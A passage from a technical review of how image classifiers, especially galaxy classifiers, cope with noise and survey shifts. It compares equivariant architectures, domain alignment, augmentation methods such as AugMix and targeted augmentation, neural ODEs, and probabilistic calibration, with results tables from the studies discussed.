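Even the ordinary network here had a rate of only 3.60%, so these low rates don't show that architecture protects far better than alignment, which left 136 of 150 attacked images vulnerable in the 2021 galaxy study. The 2021 images showed simulated galaxies labelled by a formula, so many may have been close to a border between classes. The real galaxies here were labelled through several rounds of volunteer votes and filtering, which tend to remove ambiguous cases. Ćiprijanović and colleagues clipped extreme pixel values and stretched the brightness scale, whereas Pandya and colleagues only rescaled the pixel values. The 2023 attack searched for longer, which should reveal more weak points,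 so the lower rate probably reflects the images, their processing or the networks.

### Equivariance and alignment together

*SIDDA* allows a fairer comparison. Pandya and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a D₄ network, each with and without alignment by the Sinkhorn divergence. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Source → target | Neither | Alignment only | Equivariance only | Both |
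|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan → DESI galaxies | 70.65% | 77.54% | 79.48% | 83.13% |
| Clean → noisy digits | 68.32% | 76.24% | 70.30% | 87.55% |
| Optical → radar scenes | 31.28% | 36.80% | 45.30% | 48.10% |

Equivariance alone did slightly better than alignment alone on the galaxies, though the difference was about as large as the uncertainty. On noisy digits, alignment was clearly better. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy in every case.

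If the two defences worked independently, their gains would add up. The interaction measures the departure from this:

$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{alignment}} - A_{\text{equivariance}} + A_{\text{neither}}.$$

On the galaxies, alignment alone added 6.89 points and equivariance alone added 8.83, a sum of 15.72, but using both added only 12.48, so I = −3.24. On noisy digits, the separate gains of 7.92 and 1.98 sum to 9.90, but the joint gain was 19.23, so I = +9.33. Based on the spread between runs, the uncertainties in these interactions are about 2.8 and 3.1 points. The positive interaction is therefore probably real, although three runs is a small number, while the negative one could easily be chance.

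Comparing source and target accuracy helps to explain the difference. On the galaxies, equivariance also raised accuracy on the source survey, from 81.5% to 86.7%. Much of its benefit was therefore unrelated to the shift between surveys. On the new survey, accuracy fell by 10.8 points for the ordinary network and 7.2 for the equivariant one. Alignment reduced these drops to 4.0 and 4.5 points, so equivariance and alignment seem to have corrected some of the same errors.

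On the digits, the ordinary network lost 27.3 points under noise and the equivariant one lost 27.0, so symmetry by itself gave almost no protection, in contrast to the 2023 galaxy results. But it made alignment much more effective. With alignment, the ordinary network lost 19.1 points and the equivariant one lost 9.9.

Pandya and colleagues had predicted such an effect, reasoning that a network with fewer possible features would produce source and target latent distributions that are already similar and so easier to align. Consistent with this, the Jensen–Shannon distance they measured between clean and noisy digits before alignment was largest in the ordinary network and shrank as the symmetry group grew. The equivariant network also separated the source classes better, which should help alignment match each noisy digit to the right class.

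They then varied the size of the group in another experiment on the noisy digits.

| Group | Without alignment | With alignment | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ (one reflection) | 63.69% | 75.35% | 11.7 |
| D₂ | 67.88% | 84.98% | 17.1 |
| D₄ | 70.30% | 87.70% | 17.4 |
| D₈ | 71.67% | 88.96% | 17.3 |

Accuracy rose with each increase in symmetry, but the gain from alignment stopped growing at D₂. Further increases helped the aligned and unaligned networks about equally.

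Symmetry itself may not be responsible. Handwritten digits produced the largest interaction, yet they lack the symmetry of galaxies, since a 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. The D₄ network was also much wider, with 64, 128 and 256 feature maps in its three convolutional layers, compared with 8, 16 and 32 in the ordinary network. Testing an ordinary network of equal width would show how much this mattered. The D₄ network's latent vectors also aren't exactly invariant. After pooling over orientations, the digit network still has a 4 by 4 grid of positions, and the next layer has separate weights for each one. This may help it tell a 6 from a 9, but it means the experiment doesn't test perfect invariance.

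Combining the equivariant network with alignment also worked well on other perturbations. When both networks used alignment, the equivariant one was 93.0% accurate on blurred digits and the ordinary one 85.7%. On noisy pictures of lines, circles and rectangles, the figures were 99.7% and 78.2%. On simple simulated stars and galaxies with added noise, they were 97.2% and 91.3%.

The interaction also depends on the alignment loss. Pandya and colleagues repeated the noisy-digit test with nearly exact optimal transport, and accuracy was 86.6% for the equivariant network and 75.5% for the ordinary one. These results were close to those of their own method, but training took more than twice as long. With MMD, the accuracies were only 72.9% and 68.9%. This comparison is probably unfair to MMD, because they used a single Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.05, which is far too narrow for their normalised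 latent vectors. Two unrelated vectors of this kind in 256 dimensions would typically be about 20 apart, so a wider kernel might have done much better.

All these networks trained on randomly rotated, flipped and shifted images, so the ordinary networks could learn approximate rotation symmetry from the data. The experiment therefore compares learning the symmetry with building it in. None of the networks trained on labelled images with added noise or blur, so the experiment can't show whether equivariance or alignment would still help a network trained on such images.

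### A shift too large for either defence

The optical and radar images come from MRSSC2, a collection of satellite scenes in seven classes, including city, desert and river. Optical images record reflected sunlight, while radar images record how strongly the ground scatters microwaves back, so a feature that identifies a river in one may be absent from the other.

Equivariance raised accuracy by 14 points on the radar images and 12.6 on the optical ones. Changing sensors still lowered accuracy by about 45 points in the ordinary network and 43 in the equivariant one, so the equivariant network was better at recognising scenes but hardly more robust to the change. Alignment raised accuracy on the radar images by 5.5 points in the ordinary network and 2.8 in the equivariant one, but it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on optical images by 4.9 points. Even with both defences, the network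 misclassified more than half of the radar images.

Pandya and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned poor features even before alignment, since the classes did not form clear clusters in latent space. They suggest aligning earlier layers as well, using larger networks, or using domain-adversarial training. They tested none of these on the radar images.

### Confidence on the new data

A wrong prediction does less harm if the network gives it low confidence. Pandya and colleagues therefore measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on the target images.

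| Target | Neither | Alignment only | Equivariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI galaxies | 0.324 | 0.301 | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| Noisy digits | 0.409 | 0.355 | 0.390 | 0.250 |
| Blurred digits | 0.384 | 0.272 | 0.340 | 0.181 |
| Radar scenes | 0.422 | 0.446 | 0.407 | 0.452 |

In the first three rows, the combination had the lowest error, but at 0.18 to 0.25 it was still large. The best result was on the noisy geometric shapes, where alignment reduced the equivariant network's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.013. In the radar test, alignment made the ordinary network more accurate but worse calibrated, so better accuracy after alignment doesn't guarantee more reliable confidence.

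Equivariance can also worsen calibration. On noisy simulated stars and galaxies, the ordinary network had a calibration error of 0.17, and the equivariant one had 0.29. Alignment reduced the equivariant network's calibration error to 0.05.

Calibration error can come from too little confidence as well as too much. On clean digits, the unaligned ordinary network had an accuracy of 95.6% and a calibration error of 0.161. Because the network was wrong 4.4% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 0.044 of that error, so most of it must come from correct predictions made with needlessly low confidence. By the same reasoning, underconfidence accounts for at least half of the error that remained on noisy digits when both defences were used.

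### Edge filters and downsampling

Other designs are meant to make a network depend more on shape and less on fine texture. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) adds a second branch to a standard image network. This branch converts the image to greyscale and measures edges in 16 orientations, using filters that stay fixed during training and so can't adapt to the textures of the training images.

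The branch then smooths its feature maps by moving each value towards those of its four neighbours:

$$X' = X + 0.12\,\Delta X,$$

where ΔX is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the value itself. An isolated spike of 1 shrinks to 0.52, and each neighbour rises to 0.12. One such step reduces independent noise by about 43%, although the network later adds the unsmoothed map back in, which weakens the effect.

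All the networks were trained only on clean images. The table shows their accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over three training runs and over 15 corruptions at five strengths each.

| Test images | Standard network | Accuracy | ODF-Net version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-50 | 42.5% | 48.7% |

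With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 62% to 73% on Gaussian noise and from 52% to 70% on glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels. It rose only two points on JPEG compression and fell nearly four on fog. Patel and colleagues explain that fog leaves local texture readable, so a network that relies on texture loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, the smaller ODF-Net also did two points worse on impulse noise.

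Patel and colleagues removed the deepest stage of the original network to make room for the new edge branch, and they acknowledge that they didn't test the shortened network by itself. Shortening the network could account for part of the 5.8-point gain. In two versions, the edge branch only adjusted the strength of the main branch's features and didn't pass its own to the classifier, but these still scored about 72% on CIFAR-10-C, two points above the full standard network. The standard networks were also weak, with only 86% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, because the researchers didn't train them on cropped or flipped images.

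A smaller change is to how networks shrink their feature maps. Keeping every second value turns the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 into all ones or all zeros, depending on the starting position, an error called aliasing. Averaging each adjacent pair first gives 0.5 in both cases.

Average pooling should also limit the effect of damaged pixels. Max pooling, the common alternative, keeps only the largest value in each block. If one faulty pixel has the value 1 and its three neighbours are 0, max pooling passes on 1, while average pooling passes on 0.25. Averaging four values also halves independent noise, whereas taking their maximum raises the result by about one standard deviation. Pandya and colleagues report that all the networks in the 2023 galaxy study used average pooling to reduce aliasing, so that study can't show how much it helped. The smaller network in *DeepAdversaries* used max pooling, which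 may have made it more vulnerable to one-pixel attacks.

### Layers as steps in time

Ćiprijanović and colleagues name another architectural defence, which treats a network as a physical system that changes over time. A residual network, such as ResNet18, computes each new latent vector by adding a correction to the previous one:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t).$$

This is the explicit Euler method, the simplest way of solving the differential equation dh/dt = f(h) step by step. The implicit version evaluates the correction at the new point instead:

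$$h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_{t+1}).$$

The unknown $h_{t+1}$ appears on both sides, so every layer has to solve an equation, which takes more computing.

Suppose f(h) = −3h, and noise has moved the starting vector by 1. In the explicit version, each layer multiplies the difference by 1 − 3 = −2, so its size after three layers is 8. In the implicit version, each layer divides the difference by 1 + 3 = 4, so after three layers it is about 0.016. *IM-BERT* (2025), which applies implicit steps to the language model BERT, cites this stability as the reason implicit steps resist perturbations better. But the advantage depends on f. If f(h) = 0.5h, an explicit layer multiplies the difference by 1.5 and an implicit one by 2, so the implicit version amplifies the noise more.

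Researchers can instead train f so that nearby vectors move closer together, a property called contraction. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) does this with a penalty during training and illustrates it on noisy images of digits and clothing. But contraction can also pull different classes together. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) gives each class its own point of attraction to try to avoid this. Training then matches the region that flows towards each point to the region where the classifier predicts that class.

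They compared this method, Zubov-Net, with a standard ResNet18 and a plain neural ODE, a network that solves such a differential equation without any stability requirement. The table gives average accuracy over eight natural corruptions, including noise, blur and changes in contrast.

| Images | ResNet18 | Plain neural ODE | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.1% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
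| CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 28.6% | 33.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 29.3% | 29.9% | 33.2% |

Treating the last part of the network as a continuous process added less than one point in each case. Controlling where that process leads added three to five more. Compared with the plain version, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and rose on the other three datasets. All the ODE versions first pass the image through a ResNet18, so the stable part receives features that noise has already distorted. It can correct small shifts, but it can't restore information that the earlier layers lost. This may be why accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was still less than half the 71.5% on clean ones.

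### Transformers and pretrained models

Transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. They usually normalise each image separately, which avoids the problems that mixed batches cause for batch normalisation. However, Niu and colleagues found that models that normalise this way can still collapse during adaptation.

The effects of architecture and training data are hard to separate in large pretrained models. Schneider and colleagues' Instagram-trained network, which gained nothing from new normalisation statistics, was convolutional, so a transformer design can't explain its robustness. A fair comparison of architectures would require training a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size on the same images.

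## Is it enough to add the perturbations to the training data?

The simplest defence against noise is data augmentation, which here means training on noisy copies of the labelled images. Augmentation requires a way to imitate the perturbation, whereas alignment requires a sample of the perturbed data. The galaxy studies did not compare alignment with training on both clean and perturbed labelled images, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

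Augmentation has a clear advantage over domain adaptation when the detector noise is known. Engineers can measure a detector's readout noise in the laboratory, and photon noise can be calculated from the brightness of each pixel. Every noisy copy keeps its correct label, so training can't match noisy spirals to clean ellipticals, as alignment sometimes does.

Alignment has the advantage when the fault is unknown, as with the SPHEREx artifacts. Neither alignment nor augmentation can prepare for such a fault, but alignment can start once enough affected images arrive. By then, researchers can also study the fault and try to imitate it, so alignment is most useful for faults that are common in the new data but hard to reproduce.

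### How noise flattens a network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noisy copies do to a network. Suppose the network computes y(x) from a single input x, the correct output is t, and training adds random noise with mean zero and a small variance η² to x. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is approximately

$$(y-t)^2 + \eta^2 (y')^2 + \eta^2 (y-t)\,y'',$$

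where y′ is the slope of the function and y″ its curvature. Near the best fit, y is already close to the average correct output, so the last term averages out to almost nothing. What remains is the ordinary error plus the noise variance times the squared slope. Training with noise therefore favours flatter functions. With many inputs, the penalty adds up the squared slopes for all of them. Bishop found a similar penalty for the loss that classifiers normally use.

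For example, let x be −1 for ellipticals and +1 for spirals, let t have the same values, and let the network be y = wx. Without noise, w = 1 fits perfectly. With noise, the average error is exactly

$$(w-1)^2 + \eta^2 w^2,$$

which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + η²). For η = 0.5 that gives w = 0.8, so a disturbance of 0.5 in the input now moves the output by 0.4 instead of 0.5.

This alone doesn't prevent any errors, because the border between the classes stays at 0. It helps when the network can choose between features. Suppose a galaxy's overall shape gives ±1 and its fine detail gives ±0.1, and both identify the class perfectly in clean images. A network could use the shape with weight 1 or the detail with weight 10. If noise with η = 0.1 affects both features, a network that uses detail misclassifies 16% of the galaxies, while one that uses shape makes practically no errors. The penalty is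 1 for using detail and 0.01 for using shape, so training with noise strongly favours shape.

The formula also suggests why the protection may not carry over to other perturbations. Random noise that moves images in one direction penalises the slope only in that direction. Independent noise in every pixel covers all directions, but the result holds only for small changes around each image. Blur can move an image much further, and always in the same direction, so its effect doesn't average out. The protection can be so narrow that Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network failed on JPEG versions of the noisy images it could otherwise classify.

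### Mixing many alterations

One response is to train on a wide variety of alterations. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) alters an image with one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels. It independently makes three altered versions this way, averages them with random weights, and blends the average with the original image, again with a random weight. Blending in the original limits the damage from long chains of operations, which can make an image unrecognisable.

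Each training step uses the original image and two such mixtures. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2),$$

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the three versions. The second term, the consistency loss, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the three predictions from their mean. If the network gives "spiral" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a two-class problem, the term is about 0.14. If all three predictions agree, it is zero.

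Like alignment, this loss pulls clean and altered images together, but it compares each image with its own altered copies, whereas alignment compares whole distributions. It therefore can't match one class to another unless an operation changes an image's class. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some operations do, as when swapping the colours in a photograph of a bird makes it look like another species.

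The table shows how much each part contributed to one network's error rate on corrupted images. The training operations included no noise or blur, and the researchers also removed contrast and brightness changes because these resemble the test corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
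| Mixing without consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

### Similar and dissimilar corruptions

AugMix reduced errors on noise and blur without training on either, but this may not reflect general robustness. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggest another explanation. An average of several shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur, so a network can train on something close to blur even if blur isn't on the list of operations.

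To test this, they trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations. They described each alteration by the average shift it caused in images' positions in the latent space of a separate network. For each test corruption, they measured the distance to the most similar alteration produced by each combination. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, combinations that came closer to the corruption tended to give lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

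A few training examples similar to a perturbation are enough to protect against it. In one experiment, the training images contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was nearly zero. Because each corruption needs only a small share of the training images, broad augmentation schemes can protect against many at once.

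Mintun and colleagues then built a second set of test corruptions, chosen to be unlike the standard ones but about equally hard for a network trained with only default augmentation. The table gives error rates. AutoAugment applies sequences of operations that a computer search selected, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image.

| Added augmentation | CIFAR-10, standard corruptions | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet, standard corruptions | ImageNet, dissimilar |
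|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's benefit shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix's shrank from 8.9 to 5.3. Training on the wrong perturbation can also increase the error. Patch Gaussian raised the CIFAR-10 error from 42.9% to 59.5% on simulated chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colours of an image relative to each other.

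Newer methods score higher on the standard corruptions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, train on computer-generated images repainted in the style of other pictures and reach 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The repainting makes the images less realistic by a common measure but more useful for training. It works well with only some other augmentations, so adding more kinds of alteration doesn't always help.

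*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) links broad benefits to augmentations that sometimes produce images close to the original. Every such method it tested improved overall robustness across corruptions, attacks and new image styles. This fits Bishop's result that training on small changes to each image flattens the learned function around it. A method can improve overall robustness and still fail on particular corruptions.

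Overlap between training and test perturbations remains a concern. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a classifier trained with and without the kinds of zoom and brightness change used in the test. The version trained with them does better on clean images, but the researchers base their conclusions about robustness on the version trained without them. They add that this version was still trained with blur and noise, which may have helped it.

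### Passing simulations through an instrument model

When the training data come from a simulator, researchers can use forward modelling, which imitates the whole measurement, instead of adding generic alterations. *The GOGREEN Survey* (2026) describes a typical way to turn sharp space-telescope images into imitations of ground-based ones: blur each image to match the ground-based telescope, add Gaussian noise, and resample the result to the ground-based camera's larger pixels.

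Whether it is enough depends on how realistic the added perturbations are. Bottrell, Hani and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predictions of galaxy merger stage*, trained networks to sort simulated galaxies into isolated galaxies, interacting pairs and recent mergers. One set of training images had no observational effects, a second had realistic blur and sky noise, and a third placed the simulated galaxies into real images of the sky. Networks trained on the first two sets did poorly on images of the third kind, while networks trained on the third reached 87.1%. Real sky images also contain neighbouring stars and galaxies, which added blur and noise don't reproduce.

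When they used simple maps of the stars instead of calculating how light passes through dust, which takes much more computation, accuracy was 79.6%. They concluded that realistic observing conditions mattered more than modelling the light realistically. The test galaxies were simulated too, so the study doesn't measure how well the networks would classify real ones.

Forward modelling of this kind also uses unlabelled target data, so its contrast with alignment is less sharp. Bottrell and colleagues needed real sky images, and *GalSBI* (2026) estimates the blur for its simulated images from stars in the real survey. Both methods use the target data to characterise the instrument, then apply the results to labelled simulations.

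Neural networks can even learn the instrument's effects without an explicit model of them. In *Learning What's Real*, Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 galaxies that two telescopes had both photographed. One network describes a galaxy from the first telescope's image. Another describes the second telescope's blur and noise from its images of up to five neighbouring galaxies. A third combines the two descriptions to generate the original galaxy as the second telescope would record it. In principle, such a system could turn labelled images from an old survey into training images for a new one. However, it needs objects that both instruments have observed, so it can't translate between simulated and real images, for which no such pairs exist.

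### Eight real datasets

The broadest comparison of augmentation and alignment comes from outside astronomy. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with real distribution shifts and tested three families of methods that use such examples.

The alignment methods were domain-adversarial training and CORAL, which penalises differences between the means and covariances of the source and target latent vectors.

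The simplest self-training method updates its pseudo-labels at every step. FixMatch does too, but it labels a mildly altered copy of each image and trains the network to give a strongly altered copy the same label. Noisy Student trains one network fully, uses it to label the new data, then trains a second network on altered versions of those data.

The self-supervised methods first train on unlabelled data with an artificial task, then on the labelled source data. For images, SwAV clusters similar pictures and trains the network to put two altered copies of a picture in the same cluster. For text, the network learns to fill in missing words.

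On the four image tasks that allowed it, the researchers trained every method with random image alterations, and also ran regular training without them. They chose settings using labelled data from a separate validation domain, such as another hospital, without using the target's labels.

| Task | What is new in the target | Regular, no augmentation | Regular, augmented | CORAL | Domain-adversarial | Best other method |
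|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 70.8 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 91.4 (SwAV) |
| Animals in wildlife photos | Camera | 30.6 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) |
| Land use from satellites | Year and region | 33.7 | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) |
| Wealth from satellites | Country | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 (SwAV) |
| Wheat heads in fields | Place and time | 50.5 | – | – | – | 49.3 (Noisy Student) |
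| Effects of molecules | Chemical structure | 28.3 | – | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) |
| Toxic online comments | Groups mentioned | 66.6 | – | – | – | 66.9 (pseudo-labels) |
| Ratings in reviews | Reviewer | 54.2 | – | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.9 (missing words) |

Higher scores are always better. The wealth score is a correlation, and the others are percentages. The percentages measure accuracy, except for animals (macro-F1) and molecules (average precision). The scores for land use, comments and reviews cover only the group with the worst or nearly worst result.

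Neither alignment method beat the best regular training on any of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. Some of the differences are tiny, as with land use, but the difference on tumour slides is large. On the slides, augmentation raised the accuracy of regular training from 70.8% to 82.0% without any images from the new hospital. Domain-adversarial training had the same augmentation and 600,000 unlabelled images from that hospital, yet reached only 68.4%. Results on this task varied by seven to nine points between runs for regular training and both alignment methods. CORAL's four-point deficit could therefore be chance, but the domain-adversarial deficit of 13.6 points probably isn't.

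The researchers' implementations weren't obviously at fault. On a standard transfer from photographs to sketches, every method except CORAL beat regular training.

Augmentation helped most where it resembled the real change. Hospitals stain tissue differently, so the same kind of tissue can vary in colour, and the augmentation included random colour changes. Augmentation made no difference on the wealth task, where the images have seven colour channels and the shift is between countries.

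Unlabelled data from the new hospital were still valuable. Noisy Student reached 86.7% with them and SwAV 91.4%, but both methods also rely heavily on augmentation. The tumour result is therefore stronger evidence against these forms of alignment than against using target data. The experiments also didn't include alignment without augmentation.

### Later results on the tumour slides

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, aimed augmentation at the known difference between hospitals. They varied the colours of the two stains, which mostly differ for technical reasons, and left the cell shapes unchanged. With no data from the new hospital, accuracy rose to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the competing methods, which included generic augmentations, CORAL and domain-adversarial training.

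They explain the gain with a simple linear model. Suppose p features vary between hospitals, only a few of them are useful, and the training data come from D hospitals. If D is smaller than p, the extra error of regular training on new hospitals is at least

$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right),$$

where K is the extra error of a model that ignores all p features. In their simulations, 5 features were useful and 500 were not, so with 50 hospitals the extra error would still be at least 90% of K, however many images each hospital supplied. Randomising only the 500 useless features removes most of this problem. Randomising all 505 leaves the extra error at K for any number of hospitals, because the useful features disappear as well.

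Their wildlife data show the same pattern. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds raised macro-F1 on new cameras from 30.2% to 34.7%. Using only backgrounds from places where the species occurs raised it to 36.5%, because habitat helps identify the species. Alignment may also discard useful information, as in the example of the spiral arms.

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) combined targeted augmentation with self-supervised training on unlabelled data. They tested it on the tumour slides and on astronomical objects, such as supernovae, whose brightness changes over time. The labelled objects were mostly near and bright, while many target objects were distant and faint.

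For these objects, the augmentation simulates a greater distance. It fits a smooth curve to the brightness measurements, stretches it in time and wavelength as the expansion of the universe would, and dims it. Pretraining hides 60% of each object's measurements and trains the network to fill them in. The table gives target accuracy.

| Training | Tumour slides | Astronomical objects |
|---|---|---|
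| Regular | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Pretraining on unlabelled data | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| Both | 94.9% | 79.9% |

On the slides, either method alone brought most of the benefit. On the astronomical objects, the separate gains add up to about 13 points, but using both methods together gained nearly 19. Qu and Xie suggest that this is because some target objects don't resemble any altered copy of a labelled object. Pretraining can link these objects to others that do, which lets the label carry over.

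Alignment methods still look weak on the slides in this later work. Qu and Xie list 64.5% for domain-adversarial training and 62.3% for CORAL. They credit these figures to Sagawa and colleagues, whose own table gives 68.4% and 77.9%. Both sets of figures are lower than the result for regular training with augmentation.

However, the benchmark may be unfair to alignment. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out that the unlabelled images from the new hospital may be distributed differently from the labelled test images. If the unlabelled images contain a different share of tumours, for example, alignment would match the network to the wrong proportions.

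Large pretrained models have since reduced the problem but not removed it. Gao and colleagues trained CLIP on the slides and reached 96.0% on the new hospital without targeted augmentation and 97.1% with it, compared with more than 99% on familiar hospitals. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) also describes the shift between hospitals as persisting even with strong pretrained models.

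### Changes that augmentation misses

The tumour slides suit augmentation because researchers knew what differed and could imitate it. Even plain noise can be hard to imitate exactly. In *The GOGREEN Survey*, the simulated noise was Gaussian, but the noise in the real images was correlated between pixels because each image combines several exposures.

Such a mismatch can matter because a network trained on independent noise may learn to average neighbouring pixels. Averaging four pixels halves independent noise, but if the noise in every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5, about 79% of it remains. The averaged feature is then nearly 60% noisier than it was in training. Alignment to real images would at least include the correct noise.

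Simulators make errors that random noise can't reproduce, because missing physics systematically changes the average image and zero-mean noise doesn't. Access to target data doesn't guarantee success either, since neither the scatter-augmented nor the adapted network for galaxy clusters beat the plain one on the second simulation.

Kharuk's air showers are a better case for alignment, which corrected most of the error caused by a wrong distance exponent in the simulator. Adding random noise to the pulses would not have changed the exponent. Simulating showers with many exponents would probably have worked too, but only a researcher who already suspected the exponent would have thought to vary it.

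## What does probabilistic modelling add?

Domain adaptation and data augmentation are meant to make a network classify noisy images correctly. A probabilistic model also estimates how likely each prediction is to be wrong, which can help even when nothing can restore the accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 430 of 1,000 noisy galaxies correctly, about the same share as the regularly trained ResNet18. If it assigns 90% confidence to 150 of the 1,000 labels and 35% to the rest, and these confidences match the actual accuracy, an astronomer can keep the 150 and expect about 135 to be correct. If it assigns 90% confidence to all 1,000, the astronomer can't tell which labels to trust.

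Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class proportions is perfectly calibrated but uninformative (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*).

### What the main methods compute

Regular training produces one set of weights w. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over possible weights, and uses the training data D to update it to a posterior:

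$$p(w|D) \propto p(D|w)\,p(w).$$

Its prediction for an input x is an average over all weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw.$$

Ideally, different plausible weights would give similar predictions on familiar images and different predictions on unfamiliar ones, making the average less confident there. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, approximates it closely. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, and Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

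A deep ensemble trains several ordinary networks from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. If three networks give "spiral" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ensemble gives it 0.6. But if noise causes all three to make the same error and give 0.9, the ensemble also gives 0.9.

Neural posterior estimation, a form of simulation-based inference, computes a distribution over the physical parameters θ rather than over the network's weights. The network learns from simulated pairs of parameters and observations by minimising the average of −log q(θ|h(x)), where q is the estimated distribution and h(x) is the network's summary of the observation x. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the minimum is at the simulator's posterior, p(θ|x) ∝ p(x|θ)p(θ). The prior p(θ) is the distribution from which the researchers drew the simulation parameters.

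Even an exact posterior is overconfident if the simulator has too little noise. Suppose θ has a standard normal prior and the simulator generates x by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to θ. The posterior is then centred at x/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 3, the posterior mean is typically off by 1.58, and the 68% posterior interval contains the true value only about 35% of the time.

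On data unlike the simulations it was trained on, a neural network can do worse than a classical sampling method, which at least finds the posterior that the assumed model implies for the observed data. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for posterior estimation, warns that the network's answer may not match the posterior of any coherent model.

### A pixel that was always zero

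A Bayesian neural network can also be less accurate than an ordinary one on perturbed data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attribute this to weights that the training data provide no information about.

In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are zero in every training image. Each neuron in the first layer of a simple network computes a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. If pixel k is always zero, its weight wₖ never affects predictions on the training data, so the posterior for wₖ is the same as its prior.

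Suppose the prior for each weight is a standard normal distribution, and the sum for one neuron is 2 on a clean digit. Noise then sets 100 border pixels to 0.5 or −0.5. Their total contribution is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 100 × 0.25 = 25. Its standard deviation is therefore 5, so the random weights on these pixels usually affect the sum more than the digit does.

Averaging over many samples of the weights doesn't cancel this effect, because the neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. With a standard normal number u, the average output becomes

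$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,2+5u)] \approx 3.15,$$

compared with 2 on the clean digit. Regular training with weight decay avoids the problem. It looks for the single most probable set of weights, in which wₖ is zero, so noise in the border pixels has no effect.

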